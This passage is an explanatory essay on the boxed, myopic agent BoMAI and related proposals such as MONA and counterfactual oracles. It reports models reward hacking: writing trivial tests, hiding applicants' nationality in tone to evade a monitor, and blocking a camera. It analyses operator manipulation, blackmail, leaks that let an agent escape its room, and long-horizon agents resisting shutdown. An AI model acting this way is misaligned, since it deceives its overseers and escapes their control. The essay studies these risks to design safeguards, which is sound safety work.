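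The bound also covers only the final step towards an event. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent learns to choose heads more often. However pessimistic the agent is, an outside observer will eventually become 99 per cent certain that the choices do not come from a fair coin. Reaching that certainty is an unprecedented event, so a very pessimistic agent probably avoids making the choice that finally produces it. But once the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to that certainty, the mentor's next few flips can produce it instead. A harm that builds up gradually could happen in the same way.

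Cohen and Hutter (2025) return to the idea of hostile reasoners inside learning systems in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction, and reply to six opposing arguments, including one from 2016 that they call Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument. Most of the six involve a subroutine inside the imitator. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not carry over directly to BoMAI, because an imitator does what it predicts a person would do, while BoMAI searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. One badly wrong prediction about an untested plan can be enough to make BoMAI choose it.

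Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a reward maximiser for straying too far from a policy they trust. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and co-authors (2025) show that this penalty becomes unreliable for advanced agents if it is based on a Bayesian model's predictions of what the trusted policy would do. They also fine-tuned a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem is plausibly relevant in practice, although present systems are too weak to show it exactly. They propose replacing the rule "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

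## Whether episodes cut the agent off from the future

BoMAI's program sums rewards only to the end of the current episode. It does this from the first episode on, whichever world-model it selects, so BoMAI doesn't have to learn to ignore later episodes.

Practical agents usually get their aims from training. Developers run a neural network through many episodes and adjust its parameters towards whatever earned more reward. The finished network has the tendencies that training produced, rather than a sum of rewards that stops at a certain timestep, and some of these tendencies may increase reward in later episodes.

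A limited horizon doesn't make an agent safe, even when the limit holds by definition. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an analysis of agents with a clear boundary between themselves and their environment, calls an agent "time-limited myopic" if it pursues the largest immediate gain. It argues that agents which reason about consequences over a short horizon are still unsafe, because they would take over the world if they could do so fast enough. This is why BoMAI needs the sealed room.

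### Running the same episode again

In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, commenters looked for ways an agent with a short horizon might still pursue long-term plans. One asked whether BoMAI, after a low reward at the start of episode 117, might try to make episode 117 happen many times, with a higher reward in most of the repeats.

Suppose the episode has ten timesteps, the first reward was 0, and honest work would earn 6 over the other nine. BoMAI could try to persuade the operator to set up 99 more machines after she leaves, each of which would replay the opening of the episode exactly and then give a reward of 1 at every remaining timestep. The operator dislikes being lobbied, so she gives only 3 in the original episode. An agent that thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the hundred machines expects (99 × 9 + 3)/100, or 8.94, from the scheme, so it prefers the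 scheme to honest work.

Michael Cohen replied that no world-model contains episode 117 twice. In each world-model, the episode is a single stretch of actions on the input tape with a matching stretch of observations and rewards on the output tape. BoMAI therefore compares 3 with 6 and does the work. This assumes that its hypotheses are only about what comes next on one tape, not about which of several identical machines it is.

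Another commenter was not convinced, arguing that the agent could care only about its current run and still want extra runs, because they make it more likely that the current run is one of the well-rewarded ones. Cohen conceded that someone could construct such a world-model, in which the reward is whatever a randomly chosen copy of the algorithm receives. Until a second copy exists, the agent cannot use its experience to distinguish that model from the entry model, in which the reward is the number the operator types.

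Cohen said the random-copy model is non-benign, like the memory model, because nobody can make the copies until the operator leaves. He added that evidence would rule the model out if two copies ever received different observations or rewards, but by then the copies would already exist. His first reply follows from how BoMAI represents episodes. His second works only if the prior keeps out a non-benign world-model, which under the current design depends on the unproven Space Requirements Assumption.

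### Favours between episodes

The commenter who raised episode 117 also asked whether the agent in that episode could trade rewards with the agents in episodes 116 and 118 without communicating. The same program runs in every episode, so each agent might help the next one because it expects that the previous one did the same. Together the agents would then be planning for the long term, although each cares only about reward in its own episode.

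For example, BoMAI might use its last few messages in an episode to put the operator in a generous mood. This lowers its reward in the current episode by 0.5 and raises its reward in the next by 2. An episode's total reward is usually 6, so BoMAI would earn 7.5 per episode if it always did this.

Cohen replied that BoMAI is a causal decision theorist, meaning that it judges an action only by what the action causes. By the time episode 117 begins, BoMAI has either done the favour in episode 116 or not. If it has, it can earn 8 in episode 117 by keeping the benefit or 7.5 by passing a favour on. If it hasn't, it can earn 6 by doing no favour or 5.5 by doing one. The favour lowers its reward by 0.5 in both cases, so BoMAI never does it.

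He contrasted this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy with the best consequences and takes into account that others may be able to simulate it. An updateless agent might treat its choice as determining what it does in every episode, and would then compare 7.5 with 6. BoMAI assumes that its policy affects the world only through the actions it outputs. Its value formula builds in this assumption by holding the history fixed and giving the world-model the actions but not the policy that chose them.

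The reply therefore depends on how BoMAI plans as well as how far ahead it looks. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes how a different way of deciding can give a question-answering agent a reason to hide its abilities. The agent may believe it has logical control over other instances of itself, so that its choice settles theirs too. Seeming less capable then benefits it, because people ask easier questions of a system that seems less capable. BoMAI gains nothing by hiding its abilities to get easier questions in the next episode, since those questions affect only rewards outside the sum it maximizes.

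### A successor that decides differently

An agent that follows causal decision theory can have a reason to replace itself. Suppose a trader will pay in advance only if she predicts that the agent will deliver. Once the agent has the money, it gains nothing by delivering, so she predicts that it won't and never pays. The agent would do better to replace itself beforehand with a successor that keeps its bargains. A commenter worried that BoMAI might build such a successor, which would not have to be myopic or stay in a room.

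Another commenter gave two reasons why BoMAI wouldn't create a successor, and Cohen agreed with both. First, BoMAI cares only about the current episode and chooses a policy for all of it at the start. Recalculating halfway through would give the same plan, so it has no reason to override its later choices. Second, BoMAI can only print text, and the operator cannot build anything without leaving, which ends the episode. It might create the successor inside the operator's mind, but an agent that could do that might as well make her enter the maximum reward.

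Cohen then suggested that causal decision theory is stable whenever a policy affects the world only through its actions, though he said he had never considered the question before and could easily be wrong. An operator who has studied BoMAI's program can break that condition. Suppose she will enter a reward of 1 at the first timestep only if she predicts that BoMAI will do a tedious job at the last one, where the job earns 0 and a joke earns 0.5. BoMAI would tell the joke, so she predicts this and enters 0 at the start, leaving BoMAI with 0.5 instead of 1. A different kind of agent would earn more here, even within one episode. The locked door and the glass between the operator and the hardware stop BoMAI from becoming one.

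### Incentives that training can bring back

None of these replies automatically applies to an agent that developers have merely trained in episodes. In the example with the favours, developers might train many agents, run each for a hundred episodes and keep those with the highest average reward. Agents that do the favour average about 7.5 and the others average 6, so the developers would keep the agents that do the favour, even though doing it always lowers an agent's reward for that episode.

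David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their test resembles a prisoner's dilemma between a learner's present and future selves, in which one action gives more reward now and the other improves the rewards available later. A myopic learner should always choose the immediate reward. Some learners stopped doing so when the researchers added meta-learning, an outer process that adjusts how the learner learns based on its performance. Q-learning, a standard method, also failed the test in some cases. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment during training, so that a learner didn't encounter the results of its own earlier actions.

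These tests were small and artificial, but they show that short episodes do not guarantee a short-sighted agent. BoMAI's episodes share an operator, a record of the past and an outside world, so a trained substitute for BoMAI would have many ways to benefit from what it did in earlier episodes.

### Foresight from an overseer

More recent work limits the horizon further and tests the result on language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want and that only work together.

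Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the action at step *i* to increase

$$r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\cdots,$$

where γ is a discount on later rewards. MONA adjusts it to increase only

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}.$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can foresee that they will.

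Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They use the kind of causal diagrams that Cohen and colleagues use for the sealed room. The agent still has an incentive to manipulate whatever produces the approval for its current step.

They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both so that only the horizon differed.

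Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers did ten training runs with each method. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they think this affected what it explored.

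The same kind of model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, the right decision matched nationality every time but matched the sign of the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while its penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. When two applications differed only in nationality, it described the Welsh applicant's finances favourably and the English applicant's with more doubt. The model trained with MONA scored roughly as well as a model can without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

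In a simple grid world, an agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box entering the hole. By pushing one box in front of the camera, the agent could get both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. This increased its total reward as long as it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without camera blocking.

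The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Another version of the loan task scored each summary by how well a separate, frozen model made a decision from it. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to the tone. Approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not how it turned out.

These results are good evidence that a shorter training horizon can prevent a particular trick, since the programming and loan tasks had only two steps and the supervision was identical. They are weaker evidence about a trained system's goals. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model with a "character" from other parts of its training might still carry out a long-term plan.

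### What MONA does without a room

BoMAI ignores reward from later episodes, but it still plans ahead within each episode. It could use its first message to talk the operator into an easy standard and its next nine to meet that standard, much as the ordinary model wrote easy tests for itself. MONA rewards each step separately, which removes the training incentive to do this. But MONA's horizon is part of the training process, whereas BoMAI's is part of its program.

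MONA also has no sealed room and relies on the overseer to judge an action without looking at its results. For training, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that overseers could spend a long time on these judgments and use prediction markets, tournaments or entire research projects. If the action has already taken effect, its consequences could reach the overseer during that time, for example through someone who bribes her. BoMAI's protocol avoids this by settling every reward before the door opens. An overseer could get similar protection by judging proposed actions before anyone carries them out, but a sufficiently persuasive proposal could still influence her directly.

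BoMAI's operator can supply foresight in the same way as MONA's overseer. If she asks for a screenplay outline, she can reward it for how useful she expects it to be in later episodes. BoMAI then has a reason to write an outline that looks useful to her, but no reason to improve it in ways she wouldn't notice.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle allows rewards to depend on distant events without giving the agent a reason to influence them. The oracle answers a question, and a random device then decides whether anyone will see the answer. With a small probability ε, the machine hides the answer from everyone until the event in question has happened, and then scores it against the result. Otherwise people read the answer and the oracle gets a fixed reward *c*. Its expected reward is

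$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}\mid\text{nobody reads the answer}]+(1-\varepsilon)\,c.$$

Suppose a forecaster rewarded for accuracy is asked whether a bank will fail this year. It could predict failure and start a run that makes the bank fail. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from doing this, because its accuracy is scored only when nobody has seen the forecast. It therefore doesn't need a short horizon, and can be scored a year later.

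This design limits the oracle to predicting a world in which nobody reads its answer. It can predict whether a bank would fail if left alone, but not whether its own rescue plan would work. If ε is 1 per cent, it also learns from only about one question in a hundred. The design doesn't solve the memory-cell problem either. If the oracle's world-model treats whatever number the computer stores as the reward, the oracle could use an answer that people do read to get them to replace *c* with a higher number. Setting *c* to the maximum would remove that gain, though the oracle might still have an incentive to get people to guard the memory.

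Cohen and colleagues propose a variant of BoMAI with a similar purpose but no reward. At the end of each episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters the probability she gives it. The agent also sees a growing log of which past events turned out to be true. The score is the logarithm of her probability if the event happens, and the logarithm of one minus her probability if it doesn't. The agent tries to maximise the expected score.

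If BoMAI expects the event with probability 0.8 and the operator enters 0.6, the expected score is about −0.59. If she enters 0.8, it rises to about −0.50, the highest possible value. BoMAI therefore gains by moving her credence closer to its forecast. It has no reason to rig the event, because it predicts the log as a sequence that its actions cannot affect.

Armstrong's design hides the answer so that it cannot affect the scored event. In the BoMAI variant, the operator reads the answer and may act on it, changing the event, but BoMAI's prediction method does not account for that possibility. The variant still needs the box because BoMAI would otherwise have an incentive to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

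Cohen had an early version of this idea before he designed BoMAI, and in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* he described two problems with it. If most proposed drugs fail, a crude scoring rule would reward an agent for advising the operator to always predict failure. An agent asked how to cure cancer might also teach the operator economics instead, because that would improve her forecasts more.

### Work that cannot be rewarded in time

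As Wei Dai's example of the medical emergency showed, BoMAI suits only tasks that the operator can reward before she leaves. She can reward a proof she can check, a story she enjoys or a plausible research proposal, but she can't reward a drug because it cured patients or a business plan because it made money, since those results come only after the answer has left the room.

Dai also suggested partly fixing the emergency case by letting the operator enter one total reward whenever she liked, instead of a reward at every timestep. Cohen agreed that this reward could end the episode. BoMAI would then lose less by sending her to hospital, as long as she entered the reward before she went to the door. This removes the incentive to keep her in the room, but she still has to judge the answer before she knows whether it was right.

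Punishing bad advice in a later episode doesn't deter BoMAI from giving it. One commenter imagined that BoMAI recommends wind farms, which kill birds and so allow pests to multiply. The operator can come back and enter low rewards, but BoMAI gave no weight to those rewards when it produced the advice. She can, however, judge the next proposal better. Cohen suggested sending in a cancer researcher, who would test BoMAI's proposal outside and return with a better understanding of why it failed. Cohen and colleagues add that a team could spend the next episode asking for the best argument against a new proposal. They consider this trial and error acceptable because they do not regard deception inside the room as a dangerous failure.

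Dai pointed out that the argument against a proposal would also be designed to sound convincing. The team would need a reply to it, then a reply to the reply, and would end up searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand. Cohen accepted that the search was exponential but expected operators to get better at recognising bad reasoning, until reasoning correctly became a good way for BoMAI to seem convincing. His expectation is plausible in mathematics, where people can check each step, but less so in fields where a wrong theory can survive for decades.

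MONA has a similar drawback. An agent trained with MONA can still outperform people, but because it never learns from outcomes, it misses good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the risks it addresses were still limited.

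Paul Christiano thought the restriction would matter most where people compete, because someone who relied on answers that merely look good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers. The commenter who had raised the wind farms expected BoMAI's owners to remove its safeguards for this reason and let it run continuously in the world. Cohen replied that owners would keep the safeguards if they believed that removing them would wipe out humanity, and that BoMAI did not add to the pressure to take risks. The commenter answered that operators also have rivals, such as those in another country. A rival whose system learns from real results would have the advantage in work whose results arrive too late for BoMAI's operator to reward.

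## What happens when the room leaks

The case for the sealed room assumes that nothing gets out during an episode. No physical wall is that good, and even a perfect wall opens when the operator leaves. Whether an escaping influence gives BoMAI an outside incentive depends on when it leaves and whether its effects can return before the last reward. There are three possibilities:

- An *after-effect* leaves with the operator once the episode is over. For example, she tells a colleague what BoMAI wrote.
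- A *one-way leak* crosses the wall during the episode, but its effects cannot return in time to change a reward. Someone outside feels a vibration in the concrete, and nothing he does about it reaches the operator before the door opens.
- A *return leak* crosses the wall during the episode, and its effects come back in time to change a reward. The person outside recognises the vibration as a signal and gets a threat to the operator, who enters a reward of 1 from then on.

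Only a return leak actually gives BoMAI an incentive to affect the outside world. After-effects and one-way leaks can harm the people they reach just as much, but BoMAI gains no reward by making them harmful.

A time limit on episodes helps contain the agent, because the length of the episode can determine whether a hole in the wall is a one-way leak or a return leak. If the person outside needs two days to act on a signal, the leak is one-way in an episode of an hour and a return leak in an episode of a week. Help that arrives late also adds less reward. If an agent earns 0.95 per timestep by honest work and its accomplice reaches the operator after timestep 60 of 100, the help can add at most 2 units of reward over the remaining 40 timesteps.

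### What the agent believes about the wall

BoMAI plans with its world-model, which can be wrong about return leaks in either direction:

| | World-model includes a return leak | World-model includes no return leak |
|---|---|---|
| A return leak exists | Outside incentive, and the plan may work | No outside incentive until BoMAI learns of the leak |
| No return leak exists | Outside incentive, but the plan fails | No outside incentive |

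BoMAI usually corrects a false belief that the room leaks. It might think that someone outside is listening for a rhythm on the glass and will send help. It asks the operator to tap the rhythm, but she finds the request odd and gives a low reward, and no help comes. The world-model that predicted a high reward loses weight because it was wrong about something BoMAI actually did. But BoMAI has to try the plan before the model loses weight, and when the operator leaves the room, she takes with her whatever BoMAI said to get her to tap.

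In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a commenter asked whether the box has to work, or whether the agent only has to believe that it does. A false belief would be enough while it lasted, because BoMAI's incentives depend only on its world-model. But BoMAI learns from experience. If a telephone rings during an episode and the operator's rewards change after the call, world-models that include the telephone gain weight. When the box does work, more experience supports the belief the designers want.

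A real return leak also undermines Theorem 5, the result that BoMAI probably ends up with benign world-models. With such a leak, the true world-model μ is itself non-benign, because the operator's entries depend on outside events that the episode's actions caused. The Space Requirements Assumption is that any sufficiently accurate non-benign world-model uses more memory than μ. But μ cannot use more memory than itself, so even a faint leak makes the assumption false, and the theorem gives no partial guarantee when the assumption fails.

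The memory penalty can still help for a while. As long as BoMAI has never used the leak and the leak has not affected any reward, a sealed-room world-model predicts everything as well as the true one and needs fewer memory cells, so it keeps its advantage. If the leak slightly affects ordinary episodes, evidence builds up against the sealed-room model. Suppose the true model needs ten more cells, each cell carries a 1,000-bit penalty, and the true model gains a thousandth of a bit of evidence per episode. If the two models are otherwise equal, the true one becomes more probable after ten million episodes. With a strong leak, this would happen much sooner.

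### When the operator walks out changed

BoMAI can influence the world without a leak, because the operator eventually leaves. One commenter feared that BoMAI would hide code in a long answer, such as a blueprint, and that the code would make copies of BoMAI outside. Michael Cohen replied that he saw no connection between this and how BoMAI chooses actions. BoMAI chooses them for the reward in the current episode, and copies that appear after the door opens do not add to that reward.

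Persuasion is harder to dismiss, since persuading the operator does raise the reward. Wei Dai worried less that a persuaded operator would seize power than that she would spread bad but extremely persuasive ideas. BoMAI might give her a series of answers that feel deeply insightful and invite more questions of the same kind, and she might want to share them. Dai thought a good long-term future may require whoever controls it to have solved certain moral and philosophical problems correctly. A wrong answer that spread widely could permanently prevent this, even if nobody died. Cohen had offered prizes for good criticism and paid $40 for this one.

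Cohen's main reply was again that a disaster is unlikely when nothing is optimising for it. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence that set out to entrench absurd values among powerful people would probably succeed. BoMAI only sets out to please one person in a closed room, so the question is how often this would happen by accident. Cohen suggested that history could help answer it, and did not think that even Christianity had been contagious enough, or far enough from acceptable values, to count as an example. He added that most people with an unusual motive cannot take over the world or cause an extinction, and that BoMAI has no incentive to teach the operator how.

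This reply works well against harms that have little to do with pleasing the operator, such as teaching her to make a weapon, but it is less convincing about ideas. BoMAI would select its text to strongly influence one person's judgement, and such a text may well strongly influence other people too. It would also choose from far more possible texts than preachers have ever tried, so the history of religions may be a poor guide. Cohen came close to this point when he compared BoMAI to the first nuclear reaction. Just as people were right to ask whether that reaction's unprecedented temperature would ignite the atmosphere, it would be right to ask what unprecedented mental states might do.

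#### Watching the operator

One defence Cohen proposes is a monitor who sits in the box, watches the operator, and can set all the episode's rewards to 0 if he sees anything suspicious. The operator could not easily communicate with him, and he could end the episode if she tried.

The deterrent is strongest when honest work earns a high reward. Suppose an episode has 100 timesteps, successful manipulation earns a total of 100, and detection reduces the total to 0. If honest work would earn 95, manipulation has the higher expected reward only when the chance of detection is below 5 per cent. If the task is harder and honest work would earn only 40, manipulation has the higher expected reward whenever that chance is below 60 per cent. The monitor therefore deters BoMAI least on the difficult questions for which people would most want its help. Cohen also suggested a second observer who can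 only end the episode, but this is a weaker deterrent because BoMAI keeps the rewards it has already received.

Dai proposed limiting the number of exchanges and the length of each answer, which leaves less room for persuasion but also for useful work.

#### Repair by trial

Cohen also answered that designers can learn from failures. A hypnotised operator is not a catastrophe, so the designers can change the room and try again. Dai objected that each repair blocks one form of manipulation and leaves BoMAI to find the next. Designers who keep going until they get useful answers are therefore more likely to meet a catastrophic form than those who abandon the design after the first failure. If each new form had a 1 per cent chance of being catastrophic, the total risk over twenty rounds would be about 18 per cent. Cohen was not persuaded, because he thought the chance per round was very small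 when nothing pushes BoMAI towards causing harm outside the room.

Somebody also has to notice the fault before it can be repaired. A hypnotised operator may behave strangely, but one who has adopted a false world view will probably report that the episode went well and that she learned a lot.

#### A rival in the room

Cohen considered adding a second agent whose reward is one minus the first agent's, as in AI safety via debate. This opponent might notice what the operator misses. Cohen had proposed it as a way to get better answers, but he thought it might also make the operator less likely to become devoted to BoMAI, since a powerful adversary would try to prevent that.

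Dai pointed out that an agent about to lose could tell the operator that its rival was manipulating her and that she must not read another word from it. She could not check the claim without reading more. Cohen suggested that she stop reading the accused agent's text and give the accuser a 25 per cent chance of winning, so that an agent would rarely gain from a false accusation. Dai answered that an agent caught in real manipulation would then still win 75 per cent of the time.

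Cohen relied on an assumption he attributed to the debate proposal, that mystifying a judge is harder than exposing someone else's attempt to do so. If that is true, the accuser can explain the trick. Dai compared the judge to a computer with a software bug. If some input takes control of her directly, no explanation from the other side will help while she keeps reading. Dai found no argument for the assumption in the debate paper, and Cohen had little to add.

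#### Blackmail

BoMAI could also threaten damage outside the room. The operator can defend against this by doing nothing once she leaves, but then she has to discard every useful answer from the episode. Cohen and colleagues also argue that a threat of existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible one. BoMAI would do better with a smaller threat that she found easier to believe, which would be unpleasant for her but much less dangerous for everyone else.

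While the room is sealed, BoMAI needs the operator's help to do damage outside, so she can defeat its threat by staying passive. A one-way leak would remove that defence by letting BoMAI act without her. BoMAI would neither gain nor lose by carrying out the threat, since the damage could not change its reward. A one-way leak can therefore make a threat more credible, even though it gives BoMAI no reason to prefer one outside result to another.

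### How much a return leak is worth

Let μ be the real environment, with its leak, and let μ₀ be an imaginary environment that is identical except that no outside effect of the episode's actions gets back into the room before the last reward. We can measure the leak by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Cohen and colleagues use this distance to define an accurate world-model. Suppose that, whatever policy π the agent follows, the distributions of the episode's rewards in μ and μ₀ are at most ε apart.

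The total reward *R* of an episode with *m* timesteps lies between 0 and *m*. Its expected value is the integral, from 0 to *m*, of the probability that *R* exceeds *t*. For each *t*, the two environments' probabilities differ by at most ε, so

$$\left|V_\mu^\pi-V_{\mu_0}^\pi\right|\le\int_0^m\left|P_\mu^\pi[R>t]-P_{\mu_0}^\pi[R>t]\right|dt\le\varepsilon m.$$

The leak therefore adds at most ε*m* to the expected reward of any plan, so the best plan in the leaky room beats the best plan in the sealed one by at most ε*m*. In an episode of 100 timesteps with an ε of 0.01, that is 1 unit of reward. If the builders cut ε to a tenth, the most BoMAI can gain from the leak also falls to a tenth.

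BoMAI's behaviour improves less smoothly, because an exact maximiser acts on any gain, however small. If honest work is worth 95 and a plan to take over the world is worth 95.01, BoMAI chooses the takeover.

Let *H* be the reward for honest work, *F* the reward if an attempt to use the leak fails, and *p* the chance that it succeeds. If success brings the maximum of *m*, the attempt has an expected reward of *pm* + (1 − *p*)*F*. This is more than *H* when

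$$p>\frac{H-F}{m-F}.$$

With *m* = 100 and *H* = 95, the attempt pays above these chances of success:

| Reward if the attempt fails | Chance of success above which it pays |
|---|---|
| 85 | 66.7% |
| 94 | 16.7% |
| 94.9 | 2.0% |
| 94.99 | 0.2% |

A failed attempt loses little reward when it takes up only a sentence or two of an otherwise good answer. If failure leaves 94.9 and the chance of success is 3 per cent, the attempt raises the expected total from 95 to about 95.05. BoMAI would accept any amount of outside damage for that gain, because the damage is not part of the total.

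An attempt that could never succeed in a sealed room has at most an ε chance of success in the leaky one. An ε of 1 per cent rules out the attempt that leaves 94.9 after failure, but not the one that leaves 94.99. In this example, a 1 per cent chance of success is worth taking whenever failure loses less than about 0.05 units. The operator can increase that loss by entering 0 at any timestep in which the text seems to be aimed at someone outside, but only for attempts she recognises. If honest work would have earned 0.95 at that timestep, a detected attempt is worth making only if its chance of success is above about 16 per cent.

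The builders of the room specify its wall as a limit of X bits per episode, not as an ε, and a single bit could be enough to tell a waiting accomplice to act. In the simplest case, where the leak carries one outgoing signal and X is the capacity of the channel, standard results in information theory give

$$\varepsilon\le\sqrt{2X\ln 2}.$$

A limit of 1 bit guarantees nothing, because the formula's upper bound on ε is then above 1, and ε can never exceed 1. To guarantee an ε of 0.01, the wall has to let out less than about 0.00007 bits per episode. In the earlier example of a one-hour episode, noise a million times as strong as the signal gave a limit of about 5 bits. To reach 0.00007 bits, the noise would have to be more than 70 billion times as strong as the signal.

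### Ignoring small gains

Since a small leak allows only small gains, designers might fix the problem by making BoMAI ignore small gains. It could treat all plans within some threshold τ of the highest expected reward as equally good, and choose the one the mentor would be most likely to follow. It cannot subtract the reward that comes through the leak, because it has no label for outside influence.

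If τ is at least ε*m*, and honest plans earn the same with or without the leak, the best honest plan is always among the candidates. In the example, τ would be 1, so an attempt would have to be worth more than 96 to exclude the honest plan that earns 95. If a failed attempt still earns 94.9, the chance of success must be above about 22 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for an exact maximiser. If a failed attempt earns 85, the chance must be above about 73 per cent. BoMAI would give up only a little expected reward, at most 1 unit in 100, and the theorem that it eventually matches the mentor would still hold to within the same amount.

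The threshold only keeps the honest plan among the candidates. BoMAI must still prefer that plan, because a program that chose among the candidates at random would sometimes pick the attempt. The seemingly sensible rule of preferring what the mentor would do relies on predictions of the mentor, and Cohen and his co-authors later showed that restraints based on such predictions can become unreliable in advanced agents. The threshold also has to apply to the plan for the whole episode. If BoMAI applied it separately at each timestep, it could lose up to 1 unit every time.

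A more basic problem is that ε describes the real room, while BoMAI calculates its gains with a world-model. Under the memory model, in which the reward is whatever the computer's memory holds a year later, BoMAI can expect a gain of several units even in a room that does not leak at all. No threshold based on the quality of the wall would stop BoMAI from acting on that expectation. The builders would also have to know ε, but they can only measure leaks they have thought of.

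### An easy reward as a safety valve

A commenter proposed a different reason why BoMAI might stay in its room. He argued that reward hacking acts as a safety valve, because an agent with an easy way to get a high reward will never try anything harder. For BoMAI, the easy way is to manipulate the operator. He thought most of the design's safety came from this and that hardly anything else in it mattered.

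In the example above, an attempt can add at most 5 units because honest work already earns 95. If flattering the operator earns 99.98, an attempt can add only 0.02. If failure would reduce the reward by 0.1, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 83 per cent. The expected benefit of an attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the reward still missing, so a good wall and an easy reward together reduce it more than either does alone.

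The valve has the same weakness as a small leak. The commenter made an exception for cases in which the agent cares about the difference between 99.99 and 99.98 per cent certainty, and an exact maximiser does care. If a failed attempt loses it only 0.001 units, a 5 per cent chance of gaining the missing 0.02 makes the attempt worthwhile. Even if the designers promised the maximum reward at every timestep, an accurate world-model would still assign some probability to the operator making a typing error or fainting. BoMAI would therefore still gain from anything that made this less likely.

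The valve also limits the agent's usefulness, because BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating the operator. An operator who was very difficult to manipulate and reluctant to give full marks would get more useful work out of BoMAI, but would also make other ways to raise the reward relatively more attractive. The commenter saw this as a direct trade-off between safety and capability. Cohen expected the operator to be fairly hard to manipulate compared with other tasks, and thought the designers could adjust the set-up if she was not.

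He also rejected the argument's conclusion. He thought BoMAI is safe because it has no outside goals, which is true if and only if the box is secure. If the box leaked, he did not think that promising the agent high reward for completing a few tasks would keep anyone safe. The commenter answered that an AI that doesn't want to leave needs no secure box, and one that can't leave needs no safe motives. His first point would hold if both conditions were certain. But when the box is only probably secure and the agent is only probably almost satisfied, each safeguard covers some of the cases in which the other fails.

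The option to shut an agent down and redesign it is a better safety valve for BoMAI than for a reward maximiser with a long horizon. Designers who find that their agent only flatters its operator will probably shut it down and try something else. A long-horizon agent could foresee this and would have a reason to prevent it, even if its current reward was high. BoMAI gives no weight to later episodes, so it has no reason to prevent a redesign that happens after the door opens.

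A later proposal applies a similar idea to AI systems whose aims come from training. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers consider satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources, since refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. The main preference it proposes satisfying is a form of reward-seeking. Developers would do this only as long as nobody caught the AI behaving dangerously, and the arrangement would have to leave the AI useful without substantially increasing the risk of more ambitious aims. These conditions address part of the trade-off, because an AI that has to stay useful to keep its reward cannot stop working. They offer less protection against a maximiser that would give up a secure reward for a slightly larger one.

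### Channels nobody knows about

The wall in Cohen's design blocks every known way for information to travel. The same commenter did not trust it to hold a superintelligent AI, because there might be ways that nobody knows. Cohen first replied that nobody outside could detect signals sent through an unknown channel, and that if people ever discovered one, they would shut BoMAI down or change the room. The commenter pointed out that a channel could do damage even if nobody detected its signals, by moving matter directly or by feeding into another channel that people do use. Cohen agreed and called his earlier remark hasty.

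The commenter also noted that the plan seemed to overlook equipment to supply the computer with power and cooling and the operator with air. Cohen put the computer and its power supply inside the inner concrete wall, with a limit on the power they could draw. He suggested ice on the floor for cooling and perhaps an oxygen tank. These answers deal with known channels, and the power limit may also restrict unknown ones.

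Cohen said he was comfortable relying on a proof that escape is physically impossible, and did not regard this as trying to outsmart the AI. The commenter replied that such a proof only shows impossibility under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI would probably understand physics better than people do. He gave the example of Alcubierre drives, hypothetical devices that would distort space to travel faster than light, which might turn out to be possible. He concluded that an AI that would be unsafe with unlimited power is not safe at all, which is an objection to relying on walls in general.

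Cohen ultimately considered it extremely likely that an isolated human or computer with a limited supply of energy can transmit information only in the known ways. Even if the proof depends on that assumption, it is still useful because it reduces a vague worry about escape to a definite claim about physics.

His position is stronger for the operator than for the computer. She has only her body and her clothes, and billions of people have moved their bodies in all sorts of ways without revealing a new force. New physics usually turns up in experiments with extreme energies or very sensitive instruments, and she has neither. A computer can switch currents in patterns that nobody has tried. But BoMAI's actions are only text on a screen, so its software would have to give that text some unusual physical effect. BoMAI would also have to work out the new physics from what operators have typed.

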